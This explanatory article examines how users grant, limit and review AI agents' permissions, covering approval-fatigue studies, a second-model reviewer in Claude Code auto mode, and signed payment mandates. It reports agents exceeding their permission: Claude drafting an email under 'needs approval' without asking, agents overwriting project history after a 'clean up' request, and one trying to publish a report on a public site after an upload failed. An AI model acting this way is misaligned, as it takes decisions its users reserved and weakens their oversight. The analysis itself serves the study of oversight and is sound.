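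All of this assumes that the user is able to revoke a permission. The threat model includes the case where a person loses the capacity to direct or stop an agent without any event that a computer system would register. If the parent falls seriously ill in April, the agent's permissions remain valid, and it will keep paying instalments for a holiday that nobody can take. Bucci, Caballero and Karp want systems to check whether the person who granted a permission is still able to endorse it. They say no current standard specifies how, and a check that relied on monitoring users' health or behaviour would create its own problems.

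### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for agents, and tried out five commercial agents. They compared how each system lets a user specify a policy, derives internal rules from what the user provides, and enforces those rules.

A user might want to share the family's passport details only with the hotel. Some proposed systems let the user say this in an ordinary sentence. Others ask users to choose from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never", label private data, or write structured rules, and one accepts whole programs. A system may translate the user's choices into rules mechanically, have a language model convert the sentence into rules, or have a model predict a policy from the task without asking the user for one. To enforce the rules, some systems rely on the agent to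 comply, some have a second model review its actions, and others use ordinary code to block forbidden actions.

Three aims recur in these proposals. Twelve systems reduce the effort of setting permissions, eleven specify policies formally, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so the same rule always gives the same result. Of the twelve that reduce effort, five also enforce policies deterministically and two also specify them formally. No system fully achieves all three aims. AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest, but AC4A gives no concrete formal definition of its policies, and PRUDENTIA requires the user to make many decisions.

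Michael and Roesner think a system could achieve all three, given how often pairs of them already occur together. Such a system would still have a weak point in combining low effort with formal precision. Something has to turn the user's sentence into a rule, and if a language model does this wrongly, the system will consistently enforce the wrong rule. Showing the user the rule, as South and colleagues suggest, would help if the user can read it. None of the 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

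The commercial agents did better on later changes but worse on most of the rest. Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Agent | How it handled permissions | What users could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Offered "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked" for each tool | Stop the model from sometimes approving its own actions under "needs approval" |
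| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders on the computer | Withdraw that access from an existing session within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission | Give approval in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted freely in a remote browser | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional review by a model | Turn on the review for some tools only |

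In the Claude chatbot, the "needs approval" setting did not work as labelled. With it selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log recorded that no approval was required. Asked why by the researchers, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who chose "needs approval" had asked to make that decision personally, even though the inference may well have been right and a draft does little harm. The user could only guarantee that Claude would not act without approval by blocking the tool altogether.

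ChatGPT asked before using Gmail in chat mode, but in agent mode it opened Gmail through the remote browser without asking. Repeated requests like those in chat mode can tire people into approving them without reading. A user who had carefully limited Gmail access in chat mode would have had no equivalent control in agent mode, even though both modes reached the same inbox.

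## How much autonomy to grant

The two ChatGPT modes that Michael and Roesner tested had access to the same inbox but different degrees of autonomy. Permission determines which actions an agent can take, capability how well it takes them, and autonomy when it must stop and ask. For example, two holiday agents could have the same 5,000-dollar card and the same underlying model, but one might have to show the family each booking before it pays, while the other could pay and send a receipt.

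*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats permission and autonomy as separate settings. At its level A2, an agent may carry out a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent check confirms it. At A3, it may carry out the same action alone, within fixed bounds.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is also a choice. A developer can vary how much the user is involved without changing the agent's model, tools or surroundings. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one stops for approval before every step. Morris and colleagues link autonomy and capability more closely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as AI becomes more capable.

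How much autonomy people grant an agent depends on more than its capability, although capability limits how much is wise. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or someone interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users were probably trusting the agent with more as they got used to it.

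### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the role left to the user. Applied to the family holiday, they look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the holiday gets booked |
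|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The parent plans and searches; the agent summarises reviews when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the parent can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks what the family cares about; the parent can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a hotel and asks only for a missing password or a yes before paying |
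| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything; the parent can read the log or shut the agent down |

A user acting as a consultant influences the options, while one acting as an approver mostly accepts or rejects them. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent might ask a consultant what the report most needs to do. With an approver, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm that choice.

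Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The evaluator would first test the agent without user help, then increase the help until the agent succeeded often enough. This fits poorly with their own definition, because a capable agent would need little help and receive a high level even if its developer had built it to ask before every payment. The test would measure how much autonomy an agent can handle, but somebody would still have to decide how much to allow.

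### A cap on a biased agent

Economists have studied how much autonomy to grant since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed a person who delegates to someone better informed but with slightly different aims. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) examines a version in which the person can't reward the agent for choosing well. The person can only fix a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks the one it prefers.

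In the simplest case, the right action $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows $\theta$. If the agent takes action $a$, the user's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent prefers $\theta+b$, where $b$ is a constant bias. For an AI agent, $b$ can be the amount by which its choices are too high, whether or not it wants anything.

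With full freedom, the agent is always off by $b$ and the user loses $b^2$. The user could instead give a fixed order. The best one is 1/2, the middle of the range, and its average loss is

$$\int_0^1\left(\tfrac12-\theta\right)^2d\theta=\frac1{12}.$$

A cap $c$ lies between these options. The agent takes $\theta+b$ when that is below the cap and takes $c$ otherwise, so the average loss is

$$L(c)=b^2(c-b)+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2d\theta=b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

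The derivative, $b^2-(1-c)^2$, is zero at $c=1-b$. Substituting this gives a loss of $b^2-\tfrac43b^3$, for any bias up to 1/2.

| Bias $b$ | Full freedom | Best fixed order | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, a cap does little better than full freedom. At a bias of 0.3, it clearly beats both full freedom and a fixed order. At 0.5, the agent always chooses the cap, so the cap amounts to a fixed order. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving that, in this setting, no other set of permitted actions does better than a range with a limit.

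Suppose the right price for the family's holiday is somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000 dollars, and the agent tends to spend 600 dollars too much. That is a bias of 0.3, and the best cap is 4,400 dollars. A cap of 5,000 would help when the right price is 4,900, but it would also let the agent spend 4,600 when the right price is 4,000. The 4,400 cap takes effect when the right price is between 3,800 and 5,000, and it is the average of those prices. A user who sets the card limit at the most they could afford has therefore set it too high for an agent that tends to overspend. Even the best cap doesn't prevent overspending on cheaper holidays. If the right price is 3,200, the agent still spends 3,800.

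Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend the model to AI agents whose bias the user doesn't know. If $\bar b$ is the average bias and $\sigma^2$ its variance, and no possible bias is too large, the best cap is

$$c=1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The limit should therefore be lower when it is uncertain how much the agent will overspend. If the agent is equally likely to overspend by $400 or $800, the limit drops from $4,400 to about $4,370.

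The result assumes that the bias is never negative, which might be true of a booking service that earns commission. But many agents err in both directions. Suppose an agent aims 0.3 too high half the time and 0.3 too low the other half. The average loss under full freedom is still 0.090, but the best cap only reduces it to 0.072, because a cap can't correct the low choices as a minimum spend would. If the agent is right nine times in ten and otherwise picks a price at random, the average loss under full freedom is 0.0167, and the best cap reduces it by less than 1 per cent.

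The model also puts every choice on a single scale, but many of the errors that worry users, such as deleting the wrong emails, are not errors of degree. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes more generally that when an agent's values differ from the user's, the two must still be almost perfectly aligned for the user to hand over every decision. Less alignment is needed if the user hands over only some decisions, so users need a way to keep the rest.

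### The case for approving every action

The simplest way to keep them is to approve each action before it happens. The argument for this has five premises:

1. An agent sometimes proposes actions its user would not want.
2. The software holds every action until the user approves it.
3. The user looks at each request.
4. The request shows enough for the user to recognise an unwanted action.
5. A user who recognises an unwanted action refuses it.

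If all five premises are true, no unwanted action takes effect. There is plenty of evidence that agents propose unwanted actions, and software can hold an action back, although Claude's "needs approval" setting did not always do so. The other three premises are about people, and they must all be true at once. A user who reads half the requests, understands 60 per cent of those, and refuses 60 per cent of the bad ones they understand will stop only 18 per cent of bad actions.

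There are good reasons to doubt that users read permission requests before approving them. Users accepted 93 per cent of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because users who read every request would still approve 99 per cent if one in 100 were bad. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when they read. Part of the difference must also be that plans are more likely to need changes than routine commands.

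A controlled test by a research company that Anthropic hired is better evidence. The company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

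These testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with its own product. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent might be partly because people who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for manual approval to catch most dangerous commands.

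In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. People do this because they can otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

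The same analysis casts doubt on the premise that approval requests contain enough information. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative, so even reading it carefully would not have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

### What people allow when they do look

Two experiments examined what people decide when the request is in plain language. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants first picked the data they thought each task required, then answered 20 questions about sharing data by choosing "always", "yes this time", "no this time" or "never". Five questions included data the task did not need, and all 20 carried a warning that this could happen.

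No participant got every decision right by the researchers' standard, and only 18.7 per cent got at least nine in ten right. Participants shared too much far more often than too little. They shared 78.2 per cent of the unneeded data that they mistook for necessary, and about 38 per cent of the data that they correctly identified as unneeded. They were more careful with obviously sensitive information, and withheld their social security numbers from 46 per cent of the tasks that required them.

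Participants made these decisions about scenarios, and the researchers determined which data each task needed. Participants who shared more than that may not have minded. But a user who approves whatever seems useful gives the agent access the task doesn't justify, and asking for approval more often won't change that.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the rest to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending,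 sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Even the people who saw every action let through about 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Those who had written their own rules did worse, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. Setting a rule may also have made people feel the matter was under control, though the study can't show this.

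Some of these approvals were probably sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and a real traveller might well want that call. Such an approval is a new instruction, so the agent has extended its task with the user's consent. The comparison between groups is also weakened because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group. A day of 18 actions is too short to test the fatigue that sets in after hundreds. Still, the study shows that cutting requests by 40 per cent is not enough to make people stricter about the ones that remain.

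### Keeping the right to decide without deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's directors may have the right to reject any project, but if they know too little to choose between projects, they approve what the managers propose, and the managers have real authority.

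A user who approves an agent's requests without reading them is in the same position as the directors. The user keeps the right to decide, since every action waits for their click, but the agent's choice goes through each time. This also matters for who should take the blame.

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why this can be a reasonable way to behave. Let $B$ be what the boss gains from the project she would choose if she knew everything, $E$ the probability that she informs herself, and $e$ the probability that the subordinate is informed. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $B$ that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project, and $g(E)$ the cost of informing herself. Her expected benefit is

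$$u=EB+(1-E)\,e\alpha B-g(E).$$

Being informed is therefore worth $B(1-e\alpha)$ to her, before subtracting the effort of becoming informed. If the subordinate's proposals deliver 60 per cent of what she could achieve herself, being informed gains her the other 40 per cent. If they deliver 97 per cent, it gains her only 3 per cent, and she may do better to approve without looking. So as an agent improves, its user has less reason to read any given request, and more real authority passes to the agent even though no one decided to hand it over.

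This reasoning uses averages, which can hide rare disasters. If an agent delivers 97 per cent of the possible benefit, every result may be slightly imperfect, or a few may be terrible and the rest perfect. In the second case, the user would want to read the few bad requests but can't tell in advance which they are.

Aghion and Tirole argue that a company can also benefit when a boss gives up formal authority, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when the boss can't overrule them. Software presumably needs no such encouragement, so a user gains little by giving up the right to overrule an agent. But it is hard for the user to have enough information to use that right well. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and a fast agent that sends hundreds of requests creates both.

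One response is to ask the user about fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems, such as the coding agent Devin, in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people exercise real authority when reviewing plans. But a plan that says "remove duplicate bookings" doesn't show which bookings the agent will treat as duplicates, so some steps still need a check.

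### Asking only before irreversible acts

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask assumed that the user's answer would settle the matter. If the user catches a wrong action only with probability $q$, asking is worthwhile when

$$q\,p\,C>k,$$

where $p$ is again the chance that the action is wrong, $C$ the damage and $k$ the cost of the interruption. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause 1,000 dollars of damage, and each interruption costs the user 50 cents. An attentive user saves a dollar per request on average, so asking pays. A user who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands saves less than 14 cents, and it doesn't. If $q$ also falls as requests pile up, each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective.

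This favours asking only when $C$ is large, and above all when the action can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would make eight requests in a job of 1,000 actions. The figure is a model's estimate, made by assessing each action in isolation, and almost half the actions came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that books holidays would probably have to ask more often, because it pays deposits and writes to hotels.

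This approach requires something to identify irreversible actions correctly, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem for approver-level agents. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but the command looks the same either way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. Disclosure is another difficult case, because reading a private message changes nothing on the computer, but sending it to the agent's provider can't be undone. The user also still has to review the remaining requests. In simulations with an assumed rate of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

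### Automatic review by a second model

A second model can check an agent's actions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In August 2026, Anthropic made this approach, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without review. A quick filter allows or blocks most other actions, erring on the side of blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the reviewing model checks it again, this time with written reasoning.

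The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

Automatic review blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so human approval would have added almost nothing. As Willison pointed out, automatic review would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

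Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The reviewer did less well on cases where an agent had overstepped its permission while trying to help. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, it missed 17 per cent. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer, like the agent, has to infer intent from an incomplete instruction, so it may make the same mistake.

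False alarms are rare, but they can still outnumber correct blocks when dangerous actions are even rarer. The earlier version blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so if ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. Most false alarms disrupt the user little because the agent tries another route, though that route may be worse. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which the reviewer blocked. Each check may also use some extra computing and time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

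Wu and colleagues tested a more personal reviewer, which uses a person's past choices and those of similar people to predict what that person would allow. Its predictions were 85.1 per cent accurate, but it would have shared 15.2 per cent of the data participants said they never wanted to share, and a user would have no reason to notice. Restricting it to its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4 per cent but left roughly three-quarters of the requests for the user to decide.

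### Reports after the fact

The last option is to let the agent act and tell the user afterwards. Many experienced users have moved in this direction. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, but people who interrupt well may also be the ones who keep using the product. An agent that runs without approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt.

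Reports require the least attention from the user and suit work that is easy to inspect and reverse. For example, auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review because the programmer can compare versions later. However, any damage goes uncorrected until somebody reads the report, and by then some of it is permanent.

The refundable hotel shows how quickly this price can mount. Earlier, a 20 per cent chance of a wrong guess and ten dollars of bother made it better to book than to spend five dollars' worth of the user's attention on a question. That assumed the user would cancel in time. If $d$ is the probability that they read the report before the free cancellation period ends, and the room costs 1,500 dollars after that, the expected loss is

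$$0.2\,[\,10d+1{,}500(1-d)\,].$$

At $d=0.9$ this is about 32 dollars, and the agent should have asked. Booking first is better only if there is about a 99 per cent chance that the user will read the report before the deadline.

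## Signed records of what the user authorized

When a family lets an agent book a holiday on its own, the travel company and the card company receive an order from software and need some reason to believe that a person wanted it.

An agent's access to an account is poor evidence that the user authorized a particular purchase. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer records the order, the payment service records the charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

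The token permits access to the shopping account regardless of what the user wants that day. The retailer never received the user's instruction, "Do not buy it." A mandate is a checkable record of what the user authorized, so it would let the retailer and the payment service see that limit.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses "mandate" for the authority itself, which sets out what an agent may do for someone and which that person can revoke. A mandate is separate from ownership, so a company may run an agent and be able to shut it down while a customer holds the mandate and can revoke it. Even a thermostat has a mandate in this sense, but nobody needs a record of who set the temperature. When an agent deals with a seller that has never met the user, the seller needs a record of the mandate that the agent can't forge.

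To sign a record of what the user authorized, the signer's device uses a secret key to compute a code, called a digital signature, from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code from that text. If someone later changes 5,000 to 9,000 in the text, the check fails.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's request, the final basket and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and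 the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the process as a possible attacker. The user therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved. Ordinary code must also do all the checks.

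If the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The user reads them there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the user's wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
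5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, which checks that the basket is still the one the user approved.
6. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket and takes the payment. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the seller's statement. The hash prevents a thief from using an approved payment for a different basket.

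A user who won't be present for a purchase signs conditions in advance. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent first tells the user how it has interpreted the request. The user then signs "open" versions of both mandates, which list the conditions and identify the agent's own key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes "closed" mandates for it and signs them with that key. The wallet and the seller each receive the open and closed versions of their mandate and check the purchase against the user's conditions. The agent must not try another basket until it has a receipt rejecting the first, so that it can't use one approval for two purchases.

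An open mandate is harder to change or cancel than a thermostat setting. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry date that leaves enough time for the task, and advises developers of shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates. It doesn't specify how a user could do this from a separate wallet, so someone who changes their mind may depend on the agent's provider to withdraw the mandate.

In a dispute, an arbiter such as the card network can compare both mandates with both receipts. The arbiter recomputes the hashes, repeats the checks, and can then use the records as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep these records. It also doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so the records don't have to include the user's original request.

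### The holiday purchase, twice

Suppose a parent signs open mandates on Monday and then goes offline. Until Friday, the mandates let the agent buy one holiday package from any of three travel companies, with one card, for at most $5,000.

On Tuesday the agent chooses a package in the calm bay for 5,400 dollars. The travel company signs the basket, and the agent signs the closed mandates and sends the payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet's software checks the price against the 5,000-dollar limit and refuses to issue a payment token, so the travel company can't charge the card.

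The agent now has a rejection receipt, so it may try again. On Wednesday it finds a 4,800-dollar package for a non-refundable double room beside the container port, on dates that fall during the parent's work trip.

| Check | Who makes it | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures and expiry date | Wallet | pass | pass |
| Permitted recipient and card | Wallet | pass | pass |
| Price no higher than 5,000 dollars | Wallet | fail | pass |
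| Permitted seller and unchanged basket | Travel company | not reached | pass |
| Right week, enough beds, suitable beach | Nobody | not checked | not checked |

The parent could not easily have added the missing conditions, because AP2 defines only a few kinds of condition. The checkout mandate can limit the sellers and the items. The payment mandate can limit things such as the amount, recipient, card, total budget and number of repeat payments. It can also limit the date of the payment, but not the date of the holiday.

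The limit on items could have excluded the double room, but only by listing the identifiers of acceptable products. A parent who listed every acceptable package would already have done much of the agent's job. AP2's concert ticket example has the same problem, because "close to the main stage" is not one of the defined conditions. Someone would have to turn it into a list of particular tickets or define a new condition.

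AP2 also lets a seller bring the user back to confirm a purchase if the seller is unsure it can meet the user's needs. The travel company could have done this on Wednesday, but asking would have risked losing the sale.

The mandate stopped Tuesday's purchase regardless of how the agent had interpreted the budget, just as a card limit set through a bank would have. According to AP2, an agent may still choose badly, and the enforced conditions will only limit the damage. The agent could still use this mandate to spend 4,800 dollars of the family's money on the wrong holiday, but not 9,000.

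### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, describes a layered chain of signed credentials that serves as evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a person delegated. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes three layers, running from the card issuer to the user and from the user to the agent.

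AP2 allows a similar arrangement, in which an outside issuer vouches for the screen where the user gives consent. A seller can then accept mandates for many different agents without deciding whether to trust each agent's provider. AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement, in which the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf and sellers trust the provider to have obtained consent.

The two systems handle the user's presence or absence in much the same way. If the user is present, Verifiable Intent confirms that they approved the basket and the purchase. The Paypers reports that if the user is absent, Verifiable Intent gives the seller enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. Mastercard says it designed Verifiable Intent to work with different agent protocols and other payment networks.

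According to Pico's article, a vendor's blog post promoting a product, the specification acknowledges that the chain can prove the cardholder authorized the agent but cannot prove the agent is trustworthy.

### From "signed" to "intended"

One of AP2's stated principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and Mastercard uses the same first two words as a name. Both suggest that a signed mandate shows what the user intended. That inference needs four premises:

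1. The user signed the mandate.
2. The user understood what they signed.
3. The text captured what the user wanted.
4. The agent read the text correctly.

A signature establishes only the first, and strictly it shows only that someone used a particular key. Anyone who could unlock the parent's phone might have approved the mandate. If the agent's provider signed, the signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key inaccessible to the agent, because an agent that could use the key could approve its own purchases.

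The second premise depends on the user's attention. In the test of approval requests described earlier, only 13.6 per cent of people refused a clearly dangerous command. Users may do better with mandates, because they would sign far fewer of them and the terms concern their own money. But a parent could read "any of these three companies, up to 5,000 dollars" carefully and still not realise that it covers a double room beside a port.

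The third premise was false on Wednesday because the mandate left out the dates, the beds and the beach, partly because AP2 has no simple way to express them. The premise can also be false because the agent drafts the text. If the agent takes "by the sea" to include a container port, its misreading may enter the mandate before the user signs. The user can correct a mistake they see on the screen, but an omission is harder to notice. AP2 therefore still relies on inference about what the user wants, but it improves matters by moving much of that inference before the signature, when the user has a chance to correct it.

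The automatic checks help with the fourth premise by testing each purchase against the written conditions, so an agent that misreads the price limit can't complete a purchase above it. They don't test how well the agent chooses among purchases that meet the conditions.

### Recording priorities and trade-offs

Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, concludes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". In Wagman's example, an agent with a 5,000-dollar budget for a family holiday books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

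She argues that a mandate should also record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept or reject, and when the agent must ask. The seller's agent, the payment provider and any later arbiter should be able to verify the relevant terms without seeing more of the user's private instructions than they need to.

Rules about when to ask the user are the easiest of these to add. Wagman's example is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets people define new conditions by giving a name, a format and a method of checking. Software that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, and the seller can then ask the user to approve the finished basket. Wagman's rule would therefore have stopped Wednesday's booking whether or not the travel company's software recognised it. But until sellers adopt the condition and describe their cancellation terms in a standard way, users would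 also have to approve bookings for refundable rooms.

Priorities are much harder for a machine to check. To test a condition, the software only has to examine the purchase in front of it. A priority ranks one purchase against others. To confirm that the agent followed the user's priorities in choosing holiday $x$, a checker would need to establish that

$$V(x)\ge V(y)\quad\text{for every }y\in Y,$$

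where $Y$ is the set of holidays available at the time and $V$ measures their value to the user. The wallet and the seller receive only $x$. Even with a record of the alternatives, they would need to know how the user weighs ten extra minutes from the beach against 200 dollars.

Richer terms can also expose private preferences. To limit this risk, AP2 lets the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that a purchase requires. A seller can confirm that its package is on the user's list without learning which other packages the user would have accepted. However, a company can't check a condition without seeing it. A hotel asked to verify step-free access for a child learns something about the child's health. A hotel that learns how much extra the family would pay for a sea view could use that figure to price their next visit.

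As a compromise, the user could sign a statement of their priorities but keep its text hidden from sellers. Each mandate would contain only a hash of the statement. In a dispute, an arbiter could read the text, confirm that the user had signed it, and compare it with the holiday the agent booked. Luitel similarly proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's original request and have the user approve a structured version of it. These records would give the family better evidence that the agent had ignored what they wanted, but would not prevent a bad booking.

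A statement of priorities would still not reveal the agent's reasons. Wagman points out that a signature can't show that an agent was free of outside incentives. If several hotels meet the user's terms, the agent might choose the one that pays the agent's provider a commission, and every signature would still be valid.

### Approving each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a product that avoids many of these difficulties by requiring the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI launched it on 13 November for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who can use it with the company's "dots" agents. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it.

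*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a user authorizes an agent's purchase. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a token with a substitute card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card details.

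This resembles AP2's procedure for a user who is present. Nobody has to translate "by the sea" into conditions, because the user sees the purchase the agent has chosen. The parent could reject the double room. But the approval depends on what the screen shows and how carefully the user reads it. The parent might miss that the room is non-refundable if this appears only in the seller's terms.

Wagman thinks users shouldn't have to approve every purchase forever, and calls an agent that needs this approval a faster checkout button. But such an agent can still search, compare and choose what to propose, which is most of the work of booking a holiday. However, it can miss a purchase when the user can't respond in time, such as when concert tickets go on sale overnight.

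According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting limits such as a spending cap, a category or a time period. A limit of "travel, 5,000 dollars, this week" would allow booking the room by the container port.

### What banks cannot see

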